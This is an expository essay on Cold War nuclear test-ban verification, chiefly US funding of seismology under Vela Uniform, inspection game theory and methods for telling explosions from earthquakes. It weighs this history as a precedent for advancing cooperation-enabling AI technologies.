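# Arms control verification technology as a precedent for favoring tools that enable cooperation

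## What is the argument from arms control verification, and what background does it need?

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states build, test or deploy. No court or police force has authority over the states that sign them, so each state has to judge for itself whether the others are complying. In verification, a state compares what it has learned about another state's conduct with a standard of what counts as enough, and decides whether the agreement is holding. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on seismic networks, which record ground waves from underground nuclear explosions, and on satellites that photographed missile fields. Later they also sent inspectors with measuring equipment to each other's bases. Governments paid for this technology, for instance through Vela Uniform, a US research program begun in 1959 to detect underground tests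 by seismology.

That spending interests people who want research on artificial intelligence (AI) to make cooperation easier. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. Some agreements that would leave both sides better off never come about, because neither side can check whether the other is complying.
2. A tool that lets each side check the other removes that obstacle.
3. Governments understood this during the Cold War and paid for such tools on purpose.
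4. AI researchers could do likewise: pick out the tools that enable cooperation and advance them ahead of others.

A simple game can test the claims about checking, but the claim about governments is historical. Without that claim, the argument would offer a plausible proposal but no precedent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and largely in private hands, whereas a warhead is a narrow military object. Hatz replies that the nuclear case can still supply concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what governments might try, even if the two technologies are not much alike. The argument from verification borrows a research strategy, so it depends less on similarity than an argument for copying nuclear treaties would, but it does require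 that the strategy worked in the nuclear case.

### Speeding up some technologies ahead of others

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) calls this strategy differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop a technology with large commercial value whatever one country forbids, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People have more influence over the rate at which technologies develop, and perhaps over their order. For example, Bostrom suggested promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He also recommended surveillance because it makes necessary regulation easier to enforce, which is close to the case for verification.

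Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. Their model is clean energy, where the early arrival of low-emission technology limits the harm from fossil fuels. They recommend looking across a whole portfolio of technologies for chances to change relative timing: delay or halt the ones that raise a given risk, and advance the defensive, safety or substitute technologies that lower it. Two things have to be possible for this to work. Somebody must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and somebody must be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. (A later journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach.)

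Sandberg, one of the co-authors, lists "trustworthy verification methods" among safety technologies in *Differential Technology Development*. The same passage mentions permissive action links, the locks that reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon.

Verification is an unusual member of that group, though. A seismometer doesn't change any bomb, so it lowers the risk only if governments use its readings to reach or keep an agreement, whereas a lock makes a warhead safer whatever politicians do next. Sandberg thinks the approach works best when the helpful technology acts directly on the problem and people can assess its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Verification does poorly on the first condition. An engineer can show that a lock works by testing it, but showing that a seismic network reduced the danger of war requires looking at what governments did with it.

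The standard examples of governments speeding up a technology are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon program. Sandberg calls them bad examples, because national rivalry drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. The history of arms control verification also matters, then, because a government that paid for research to restrain a rivalry would be a much closer model for what AI funders have in mind.

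### Four kinds of cooperative capability

The AI half of the argument draws on Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, who urged AI researchers to work on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. A cooperative capability is an ability that helps an agent reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements, where the agent may be a person, a state or a computer program acting for somebody. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

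- Understanding is the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions and the behavior of others, including the beliefs and preferences behind it. Two researchers who would both gain from a joint project may never start one because the first does not know what the second wants.
- Communication covers shared language and also the harder matter of making an honest message believable when the sender could gain by lying. Speed counts too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and Washington and Moscow afterwards installed a hotline.
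- Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a promise, for example by signing an enforceable contract or by putting one's reputation at stake.
- Institutions are the rules and norms that structure behavior, from the convention of driving on one side of the road to a legal system.

Verification technology fits under several of these. A seismic network helps a state understand what its rival has done, makes it easier to believe the rival's announcement that it has stopped testing, and lets each side promise restraint on condition that the other does the same. Dafoe and colleagues mention "trusted hardware that can verify observations" when they ask which advances might favor honesty over deception. They raise this question because most cooperative capabilities can also help an agent coerce others.

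### Why checking matters

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to build a new weapon or hold back. In the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for illustration, each state gets 1 if both hold back and 0 if both build. If only one builds, the builder gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each state does better by building whatever its rival does, because it gets 1.5 instead of 1 if the rival holds back, and 0 instead of −0.5 if the rival builds. So both build and get 0, although both would prefer the outcome where each gets 1. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

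Both states already understand the game, so more talk will not get them out of it, but a conditional commitment would. If one state binds itself to hold back if and only if the other does, the other does best by holding back too. But a state can keep such a promise only if it can see what its rival is doing. Since nobody can force a great power to honor a contract, the condition usually has to work over time, with each side holding back until it finds the other cheating.

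How good does the checking have to be? Let G be what a state gains by cheating if nobody notices, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the probability that the other side does catch it. Measure both against compliance, which counts as 0. Cheating then brings (1−p)G − pL on average, and the state does better to comply when

pL > (1−p)G, or equivalently p > G/(G+L).

If undetected cheating gains a state G = 1 and getting caught loses it L = 4, the probability of detection p must exceed 0.2 to deter cheating. At exactly 0.2, the expected gain and expected loss from cheating are both 0.8. At 0.3, the expected gain falls to 0.7 and the expected loss rises to 1.2, so a state that weighs the two complies. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) derives the same condition for a state under inspection by an international authority. This mathematics came partly from game-theoretic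 studies of inspections that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s.

Officials and political scientists have often complained that such models treat every signatory as a potential cheat. Avenhaus answers that showing compliance is the best choice requires working out what would happen if a state did not comply.

The one-in-five threshold is low, so a useful tool can be far from perfect, which is much of the appeal of verification. The tool can be weaker still if the cheater has to act more than once. If a secret weapon program needs three tests, and the other side has an independent 10 percent chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is about 27 percent, which is above the threshold.

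However, instruments affect only p. The loss L consists mostly of the other side's response when it catches a cheat, and a government may do very little. If L is 0, no probability of detection short of certainty will deter cheating. The gain G also varies. A hidden stockpile that would decide a war might be worth 20 to its owner, and with L still at 4 the threshold rises to 0.83. So a checking tool removes the obstacle to agreement only where cheating brings modest gains and the injured side can be expected to respond.

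False alarms make compliance less attractive. If a complying state has a 10 percent chance of a false accusation with a payoff of −1, compliance is worth −0.1 instead of 0, and the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.22. The larger effect is on the inspector. If false alarms also harm the inspector, it has a reason to skip inspections of a state it expects to comply, and a state that foresees this has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that compliance becomes a stable outcome if the inspector credibly announces in advance how it will inspect. The usefulness of a good sensor therefore still depends on whether someone can commit to using it.

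States may also use verification technology less often as it improves, as Wittman (1989) found in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*. The inspection condition suggests one reason. If deterrence requires p = 0.2 and an inspection catches half of all violations, the inspector must visit in 40 percent of the periods in which a state might cheat. If an inspection catches 80 percent, the inspector needs to visit in only 25 percent. A small number of inspections in the historical record is therefore weak evidence that inspections did not matter.

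Moscow's reasons to comply depended on American instruments and Washington's on Soviet ones, so each side had to face an adequate p and believe that the other did too. Suppose American monitoring really gives p = 0.3 and the Soviet Union would really gain 1 from cheating and lose 4 if caught. Moscow will comply. But if American officials think the Soviet gain might be 4, they will put the threshold at 0.5, judge their own monitoring too weak and perhaps refuse to sign. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, addresses this kind of uncertainty, whereas earlier models assumed that each player knew the other's payoffs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that a system both sides see as weak encourages each to cheat first, for fear that the other is about to.

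### Monitoring, verification and the treaties

Monitoring means collecting data, such as seismic records, satellite photographs, and inspectors' measurements. Verification means judging from that data whether a state has complied, which also requires a standard of proof. Suppose a treaty caps nuclear tests at a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons of TNT equivalent, and a rival's test is measured at about 160, with a wide margin of error. The monitoring has worked, but whether a government concludes that the rival broke the treaty depends on how much doubt it will tolerate before making an accusation, and two officials with the same seismic record can disagree. According to *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, the terms *detected* and *not detected* are misleading because evidence comes in degrees. The p in the inspection condition is therefore the chance that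 the other side becomes convinced enough to act, which may be much lower than the chance that its instruments register something.

Seven agreements make up most of the relevant history:

- Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT), 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.
- SALT I, 1972: Washington and Moscow froze their numbers of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles and, in the accompanying ABM Treaty, limited missile defenses.
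- Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), 1974: the two superpowers capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.
- INF Treaty, 1987: they agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.
- START I, 1991: they agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces to 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules.
- Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996: its parties renounce all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force.
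- New START, 2010: the United States and Russia limited themselves to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, until the treaty expired in February 2026.

Governments have verified arms control agreements in very different ways. Baker recounts that the two governments relied on satellites and presumably spies to verify SALT I. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, they also declared their own weapons and let the other side's inspectors check the declarations on site. For test bans, governments look for the acoustic waves and airborne particles that explosions produce, now using an international network of about 300 sensor stations.

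How much this record can support depends on two questions. The first is whether governments developed the tools in order to make agreements possible. If they built them to spy on each other or to prepare for war, and diplomats found a use for them afterwards, the record offers examples of lucky by-products but little guidance on choosing technologies in advance. The second is whether the tools enabled the agreements. Leaders' willingness may have determined whether treaties were reached, with the quality of the instruments affecting only the terms.

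## Did governments fund seismology in order to make a test ban possible?

From 1959 onwards, the United States government funded seismology in order to make a test ban possible. Its papers show that negotiators disagreed about whether anyone could reliably monitor underground explosions, and that the State Department asked for help. The research program that followed transformed American seismology. But other officials wanted the program for intelligence or weapons research, and Soviet negotiators suspected that the Americans were using science to get out of a treaty.

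### From the Conference of Experts to Vela Uniform

Radioactive fallout turned a test ban into a serious proposal. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat; one man died and several others fell seriously ill. The Soviet Union at first wanted all sides to stop testing and arrange controls later. The United States wanted the controls first because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that a ban was a political matter but then agreed, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August.

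The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Explosions deep underground were much harder to detect, because only their seismic waves reach the outside world. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that the experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. The experts also accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downwards at some of them. A network therefore needed enough stations to record that first movement clearly from several sides.

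The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion that the network had to identify. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations, which Fedorov called unacceptable. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. Its designer, William Penney, expected the network to identify 90 percent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Soviet experts estimated that 20 events a year would remain unidentified and need inspection, while American experts estimated 100. The two sides also left open whether a suspicious event should trigger an inspection automatically, as the West wanted, or whether each state could veto one.

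Diplomatic talks began on 31 October 1958. That month the United States had fired several more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II test series, and the new records worried American seismologists. In January 1959 the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that earthquakes as strong as an explosion of a given yield might be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had assumed. Penney's 90 percent would then apply to explosions of about 20 kilotons, not five. These estimates later proved far too pessimistic, but they immediately cast doubt on the Geneva network, as did a new theory that a bomb fired in a large cavity would send out much weaker waves.

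In late December 1958, at the State Department's request, Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find ways of restoring the performance that the Geneva experts had promised. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake zones, which it thought could identify 98 percent of one-kiloton events. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for Killian* (1959), the panel also recommended a centrally directed program of basic research in seismology, a laboratory to develop and try out a complete monitoring system, and test explosions, some of them nuclear.

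In April 1959, Killian agreed with the deputy secretary of defense and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which designed and tested American warheads, on who would run this work. The AEC had the nuclear expertise, but senior people there bitterly opposed any limit on testing, so the Defense Department took charge. On 2 September it gave the work to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a small research office it had created the year before in response to Sputnik. A few weeks later ARPA placed its first order, with the Air Force.

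On 7 May 1960, just after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the White House announced a large expansion of the research, which would include nuclear explosions where necessary. Time's *Peaceable Explosions* reported that many people took the announcement for a reaction to the U-2 affair.

### The money

Published figures for the program measure different things, and comparing them carelessly can make the growth look larger or smaller than it was.

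| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| About $0.7 million a year before 1960 | National support for "pure" seismology in the United States |
| $18 million a year | The Berkner Panel's proposal for research and better instruments |
| $12 million in each of two years | The panel's proposal for underground test explosions, chemical and nuclear |
| $10 million in fiscal 1960, then a rate of about $66 million a year | Vela Uniform as a whole: research, instruments, prototype stations and explosions |
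| $202 million in total before 1970 | Spending on seismology, including the building and running of arrays and the worldwide network |
| $31 million in 1970, $8 million in 1979 | ARPA's yearly budget for basic seismological research and array development, without the Air Force's monitoring operations |

The first three rows come from Richards and Zavales, who add that Congress appropriated what the panel had requested for seismology, but not for the nuclear explosions. The fourth comes from *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), which describes the project as the largest study of the solid Earth then under way in the country. ARPA's own share was smaller, at about $8 million in fiscal 1960 and about $40 million added to its request for the following year. The AEC and other departments also took part, which may account for some of the difference. The last two rows come from the National Research Council's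 *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

The $202 million spent on seismology over the decade averages roughly $20 million a year, close to the panel's $18 million and nearly 30 times the old $0.7 million. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth similarly says in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the Defense Department raised government funding for seismology by a factor of more than 30.

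The baseline probably makes the increase look larger than it was, though, because "pure" seismology seems to leave out what the military was already paying for. *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014) traces one important instrument to Columbia University's Lamont observatory in the early 1950s, where the Defense Department funded it. Scientists used it both to study the Earth's structure and to detect bomb tests. In 1959 the government began spending more on seismology and doing so openly.

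### Stations, arrays and explosions

The most influential purchase was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey equipped about 125 existing stations, in some forty countries, with identical instruments that recorded continuously on photographic paper, and repair teams visited every six months to keep them calibrated. Before this, seismologists kept their paper records at the institution that had made them, and outsiders rarely saw them. Nobody ever built the network that the experts at Geneva had designed. The standardized network had no treaty behind it and no duty to report suspicious events.

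The second kind of hardware, the seismic array, did follow the Geneva design. An array is a group of seismometers a short distance apart. A wave from a distant source reaches each of them at a slightly different time, so analysts shift the records until the wave lines up, then add them together. With N instruments, the signal becomes N times as large, but random noise partly cancels and grows only by √N, so the ratio of signal to noise improves by √N. Going from 10 seismometers to 100, as the Berkner Panel recommended, should improve it by another factor of √10, or about three, provided the noise differs from one instrument to the next. This gain was useful because American seismologists had concluded from Hardtack II that the first movement of the ground had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice as large, as they had previously thought.

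The government planned seven small arrays inside the United States to pick up Soviet tests. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, appeared able to detect an event as weak as a one-kiloton explosion from more than 2,000 miles away, but it could reliably identify only events equivalent to about five kilotons or more. Larger arrays followed, including the Large Aperture Seismic Array in Montana and NORSAR in Norway, and they account for a good part of the $202 million.

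The program's explosions came last. In 1960 the US government went ahead with chemical explosions but postponed nuclear ones because it could not agree with the Soviet Union on safeguards. After both countries resumed weapons testing in 1961, that obstacle no longer mattered much. The program fired seven nuclear devices between 1963 and 1971. It set off the first, Shoal, in a part of Nevada where natural earthquakes are common, so that seismologists could compare explosions and earthquakes in the same rock.

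The program also benefited geology in ways that diplomats had not asked for. The experts in Geneva had hoped to identify explosions by the direction in which the ground first moves, which also shows which way a fault has slipped. With comparable records from around the world, seismologists could work this out for earthquakes under the oceans. In 1967 Lynn Sykes of Columbia used such records to show that the faults cutting across mid-ocean ridges slip in the direction expected if the sea floor is spreading. This was some of the strongest evidence for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates. Richards and Zavales credit the program with turning seismology into a modern quantitative science in little more than a decade. Much of this scientific progress would have come even if no country had ever signed a treaty.

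### Was it deliberate?

Officials said they did. A *Briefing Paper for the President's Press Conference* (1960), which Eisenhower's staff drafted four days after the May announcement, has him deny that the program was connected with weapons development and describe it as preparation for a wider ban. That explanation fits the treaty he was offering. In February 1960 the United States had proposed to ban tests in the atmosphere and under water, along with underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons. Joint research would show how to lower the limit. Under this plan better seismology would lead directly to a stricter treaty, which makes the program one of the clearest cases of a government paying for a tool so that it could agree to more.

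Press statements are weak evidence of motive, but the program's design supports the same conclusion. ARPA's original seven tasks included testing the kind of station that the Geneva experts had specified, supplying research on demand to the American negotiators, and developing techniques for on-site inspection. Inspection techniques are of little use for spying, because a country that has not signed an agreement does not let inspectors in.

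The choice of ARPA also suggests that the program had a diplomatic purpose. An Air Force organization already monitored foreign tests, knew far more seismology than ARPA did, and had drafted most of the plan. It expected to run the program and took the decision badly. But it worked in secret, and the White House wanted results it could show to the public and the Soviets during the negotiations. In April 1960 George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as science adviser, told the program's managers that the president expected them to improve detection and not merely define its limits. He probably needed to say this because not everyone involved shared the aim.

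**Intelligence.** The Air Force's interest began before the negotiations. Lizon writes in *Silencing the Bomb* that the United States started a classified program called "Long-Range Detection" in 1947. The National Research Council describes the purpose of the 1959 program as improving national capabilities to detect, identify and characterize foreign nuclear explosions, which would make sense with or without a treaty. A sister panel to Berkner's, on detecting tests at high altitude, recommended studying what the country would need to gather intelligence on Soviet tests in space if such tests remained legal.

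This motive went back to 1947, so it cannot explain on its own why funding jumped in 1959. But the Rainier test had since shown that a country could contain a nuclear explosion completely underground, so American intelligence was going to need better seismology sooner or later. Without the Geneva talks, Washington would probably still have bought seismic arrays, but it is much less likely to have given free instruments to stations in forty countries and let everyone see the records.

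A nuclear explosion fired for seismology can also serve weapons research. The program's first planned nuclear shot, a five-kiloton explosion called Lollipop, was due in September 1960. Kistiakowsky noted in *Memorandum for the Record by Kistiakowsky* that the Defense Department was building extensive installations next to it to test how well different kinds of missile silo would survive a blast. The program planned twelve nuclear explosions in all. The panel that reviewed them had never been told to cut them to the technical minimum, and three of its members told Kistiakowsky that chemical explosives could replace some of the smallest. He also thought that the proposed shots in cavities were too small to teach much about detection, and that unfriendly critics could therefore call them practice for cheating.

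The rest of Eisenhower's science advisers agreed. Secretary of State Christian Herter forwarded their presentation to the chairman of the AEC in *Letter From Herter to McCone*. In it, they described the research as "conceived to remove obstacles from the treaty" and said it would be unfortunate if weapons testing resumed because of it. If Moscow rejected every safeguard, they wanted the program to use only chemical explosives. Because of the 1960 postponement, it did so for a time.

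McCone, who received that letter, had different priorities. *Memorandum for the Files by McCone*, from June 1960, records that the president had asked him why the United States shouldn't simply carry out unannounced tests. McCone looked into it and concluded that the government could hide one or two tests but not a useful series. He also listed warheads for the Minuteman and Polaris missiles that he thought needed prompt testing. He conceded that hitting the planned yields for the seismic shots meant changing the amount of nuclear material in proven designs, and that people could argue over whether this counted as weapons development.

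A research program can also let a government put off deciding on a treaty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows that officials had mixed motives by July 1960. They were planning to let Soviet experts inspect the old bomb designs that the program would detonate. They thought there was at best an even chance that Moscow would accept, and they kept returning to who would be blamed for a failure. Eisenhower worried about the propaganda value of the offer. Vice President Richard Nixon, who was running for president, thought it would help politically to fire the research shots in September and October. The group agreed that the United States would go ahead alone if the Soviets refused.

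The science advisers, who wanted a treaty, told the president that however good seismology became, some explosions would always be too small to tell from earthquakes. The government would still have to make "a purely political decision" about whether to accept that risk. More research would better inform the decision, but opponents of a treaty could always wait for the next result.

### The view from Moscow

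Soviet negotiators thought this was what the Americans were doing. They had accepted the Geneva network in August 1958, and five months later Washington told them it was not good enough. For most of 1959 they refused to discuss the Hardtack II records, saying that the seismographs differed from those specified in Geneva. When American scientists presented the cavity theory, the Soviet side asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money inventing ways to evade it.

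In November and December 1959 seismologists and physicists from both countries, with a small British delegation, finally went through the data in a meeting called Technical Working Group 2. Barth has read the transcripts, and they make a poor advertisement for the idea that scientists can settle what diplomats cannot. Both delegations had the same explosions in front of them, and they drew different lines through the points relating yield Y, in kilotons, to seismic magnitude M:

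- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge below that. For a one-kiloton test, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, this gap of about half a magnitude greatly changed how many earthquakes monitors would have to distinguish from tests. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000 in their final report. Much of the difference came from a disagreement over which data to use. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where seismic waves arrive weakly, while the Americans insisted on using every reading.

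Barth found that every scientist in the delegations took a position that matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of arms control, and Albert Latter, who opposed a ban, presented the cavity theory together. Barth found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the Americans' written terms of reference didn't tell them to stress disagreement. The data were thin enough to support either reading. Outside the delegations, some people disagreed with their own country's position. Lewis Leet, a geology professor at Harvard, told The Harvard Crimson that the American case for extensive inspections rested on "supposed seismological data", and he also disputed a later Project Vela report.

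In March 1960 the Soviet Union shifted its position, accepting the 4.75 threshold and a joint research program on condition that everyone also temporarily stop testing below the threshold. It still objected to the nuclear shots because the Americans could use small ones to develop small weapons, and it flatly rejected an offer to fire devices sealed in "black boxes". What Kistiakowsky knew about Lollipop suggests that the Soviets had reason to be suspicious.

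The Soviet Union began new work on instruments and research at about this time. Richards and Zavales write that both governments began such work because seismology had failed to support a test ban and because each wanted to know about the other's underground tests. The Soviet Union had not yet fired a nuclear device underground, but it had set off very large chemical explosions. In March 1960 it detonated 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion in Nevada. This was an early hint that the same yield produces a stronger seismic signal in some places than in others, which matters a great deal for any treaty that limits tests by that signal. Latter dismissed the report because it lacked confirming details, but Richards and Zavales now consider it about right.

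### After the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, but Washington kept funding seismology, which suggests that it wanted the research for more than a comprehensive ban. ARPA gradually shifted the program towards improving US monitoring of the tests that the treaty allowed. Its long quarrel with the Air Force then died down, since both organizations now wanted much the same thing. Funding for large arrays continued to the end of the decade.

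After that the budget fell by about three-quarters, from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, and inflation made the real drop steeper. Part of the decline was natural because arrays cost far more to build than to study. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were again negotiating a comprehensive ban in 1979, and the new talks did not lead to another program like Vela Uniform. Skepticism about seismology's ability to detect tests also persisted inside the agency. When an interviewer for Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* asked Sykes about people who had insisted that seismology couldn't pick up tests, he recalled many "exceedingly conservative people", particularly at ARPA, by then renamed DARPA.

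## How does seismic monitoring identify a nuclear test, and how good did it become?

Analysts identify an underground nuclear test mostly by elimination. They locate every seismic event they can detect, discard those that must be earthquakes, and examine the rest more closely. In 1958 scientists agreed on only one way to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and it worked poorly. By the late 1960s better methods could identify explosions of a few kilotons from outside the country that conducted them, and the international network now detects explosions of about half a kiloton. American officials considering a test ban between 1959 and 1963 were working from much more pessimistic forecasts.

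### From ground motion to a location

An earthquake or an explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air, and reach a station first. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves. Both are body waves, meaning they pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the ground. At a distant station, a P wave completes roughly one cycle a second, and a surface wave takes about 20 seconds per cycle.

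Software at a modern monitoring center compares the average shaking over a short recent window with the average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set value. A good station may pick up hundreds of signals a day, so analysts have to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. The Atomic Energy Commission ran into this problem after the Rainier test of 1957. It first announced that no station more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometers) away had recorded the explosion. Scientists objected, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometers because of a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record shows many signals of similar size within the same 24 hours. About ten earthquakes a day are as strong as Rainier, and without knowing when to look, nobody could have told which signal came from the explosion.

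An event has four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin), so analysts need at least four arrival times to locate it. They guess a position, calculate when the waves should have reached each station, and adjust the guess until the calculated and recorded times agree.

The accuracy of an event's calculated position and depth depends on the assumed speed of the seismic waves, which differs between kinds of rock. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a three-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt deposit. Its calculated depth was about 130 kilometers, but its true depth was about 350 meters. The Soviet Union had proposed that inspectors search only 200 square kilometers around the calculated position and ignore any event with a calculated depth of more than 60 kilometers. Under those rules Gnome would have been classified as an earthquake, and the search area would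 have been in the wrong place.

Seismologists have since corrected for the effects of local rock using past events at known locations. They have also built models of the Earth's outer layers from many earthquake records. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), seismologists can use these models to locate small events in Eurasia to within 1,000 square kilometers, the largest area in which the CTBT allows an on-site inspection.

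### Telling explosions from earthquakes

To tell explosions from earthquakes, the 1958 Conference of Experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. But P waves often begin as a faint trembling that grows out of the background noise, and an analyst can't tell which way it started. One clear downward movement shows that an event was an earthquake, but upward movement at every station doesn't show that it was an explosion, because the network may have had no station where the ground moved down. Western experts also worried about stations run by the country under suspicion, because at most of them somebody could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires.

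Location and depth turned out to be far more useful. The deepest nuclear test was about 2.5 kilometers down, and almost nobody has drilled a hole deeper than 10 kilometers, so analysts can call an event an earthquake if they are confident that it happened below 15. They measure depth using the part of the P wave that travels up, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave. If P waves travel at about 6 kilometers a second, this echo from a source 15 kilometers down arrives about five seconds after the direct wave. Analysts can also call an event under the sea an earthquake if underwater microphones picked up nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found that location and depth alone are enough to identify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union.

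That leaves shallow earthquakes on land, which analysts distinguish from explosions by the waves they produce. A bomb presses evenly on the walls of a small cavity, which mainly produces P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces stronger S waves and surface waves. Seismologists therefore give each event two magnitudes, a body-wave magnitude (mb) from its P waves and a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from its surface waves. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion will usually have the lower Ms.

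In 1963 researchers compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions, matching them by the size of their short-period regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. Most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any matching explosion. The gap was even wider for a later underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands, which had a surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of 3.9, when an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude (mb) would have had an Ms of about 6.1. The usual gap is narrower. In Nevada records analyzed in 1971, it was about 0.8 magnitude units, which means that an earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as large as those of an explosion with the same mb.

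This comparison became the most reliable method for shallow events, but it came too late for the negotiators, who considered little besides P waves until 1963. Lewis Leet, the Harvard geologist who had attacked the official case for inspections, had come fairly close to finding it. He noticed that distant records of explosions often showed a strong P wave and no S wave, a pattern he called the "lonesome P". The pattern proved unreliable because many explosions do produce S waves.

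Comparing magnitudes fails for small explosions, because their surface waves are too weak to detect above the background noise. Analysts instead need stations within about 1,600 kilometers, where high-frequency waves are strong enough to measure. They filter out the low frequencies and divide the size of the P waves by the size of the S waves, correcting for the rock the waves passed through. The ratio is higher for explosions than for earthquakes, because an earthquake's P waves start out only about a fifth as strong as its S waves.

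When Congress received its study in 1988, specialists still disagreed about how much high-frequency records would help. Early trials in the western United States had gone badly, and specialists were divided over whether the instruments or the method was to blame. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that the method could identify explosions of a few tons in broad regions of the world. It works less well in places such as parts of the Middle East, where the crust weakens S waves more than P waves and so can make an earthquake look more like an explosion.

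None of these methods can distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, because both push outwards in the same way. Mines usually fire a large blast as a rapid series of small charges, which leaves a recognizable pattern in the seismic record. In 1988, single industrial explosions above one kiloton were rare enough to cause little trouble, but blasts of a tenth of a kiloton were common. Proof that a small explosion was nuclear usually has to come from radioactive material. The international network has added detectors for xenon, a gas that underground tests produce and that can seep to the surface for weeks afterwards.

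### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists convert the magnitude of an explosion into its yield with a formula of the form

m = A + B log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. A depends on the rock at the test site and along the path of the waves, and B on how quickly the signal grows with yield. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((m − A)/B). How large a test Washington's 1960 limit of magnitude 4.75 would have allowed depends heavily on the formula:

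| Relation | Basis | (4.75 − A)/B | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American estimate, about 1959 | 1.275 | about 19 kt |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, published in 1981 | 1.02 | a little over 10 kt |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Balapan, Kazakhstan, published in 1992 | 0.40 | about 2.5 kt |

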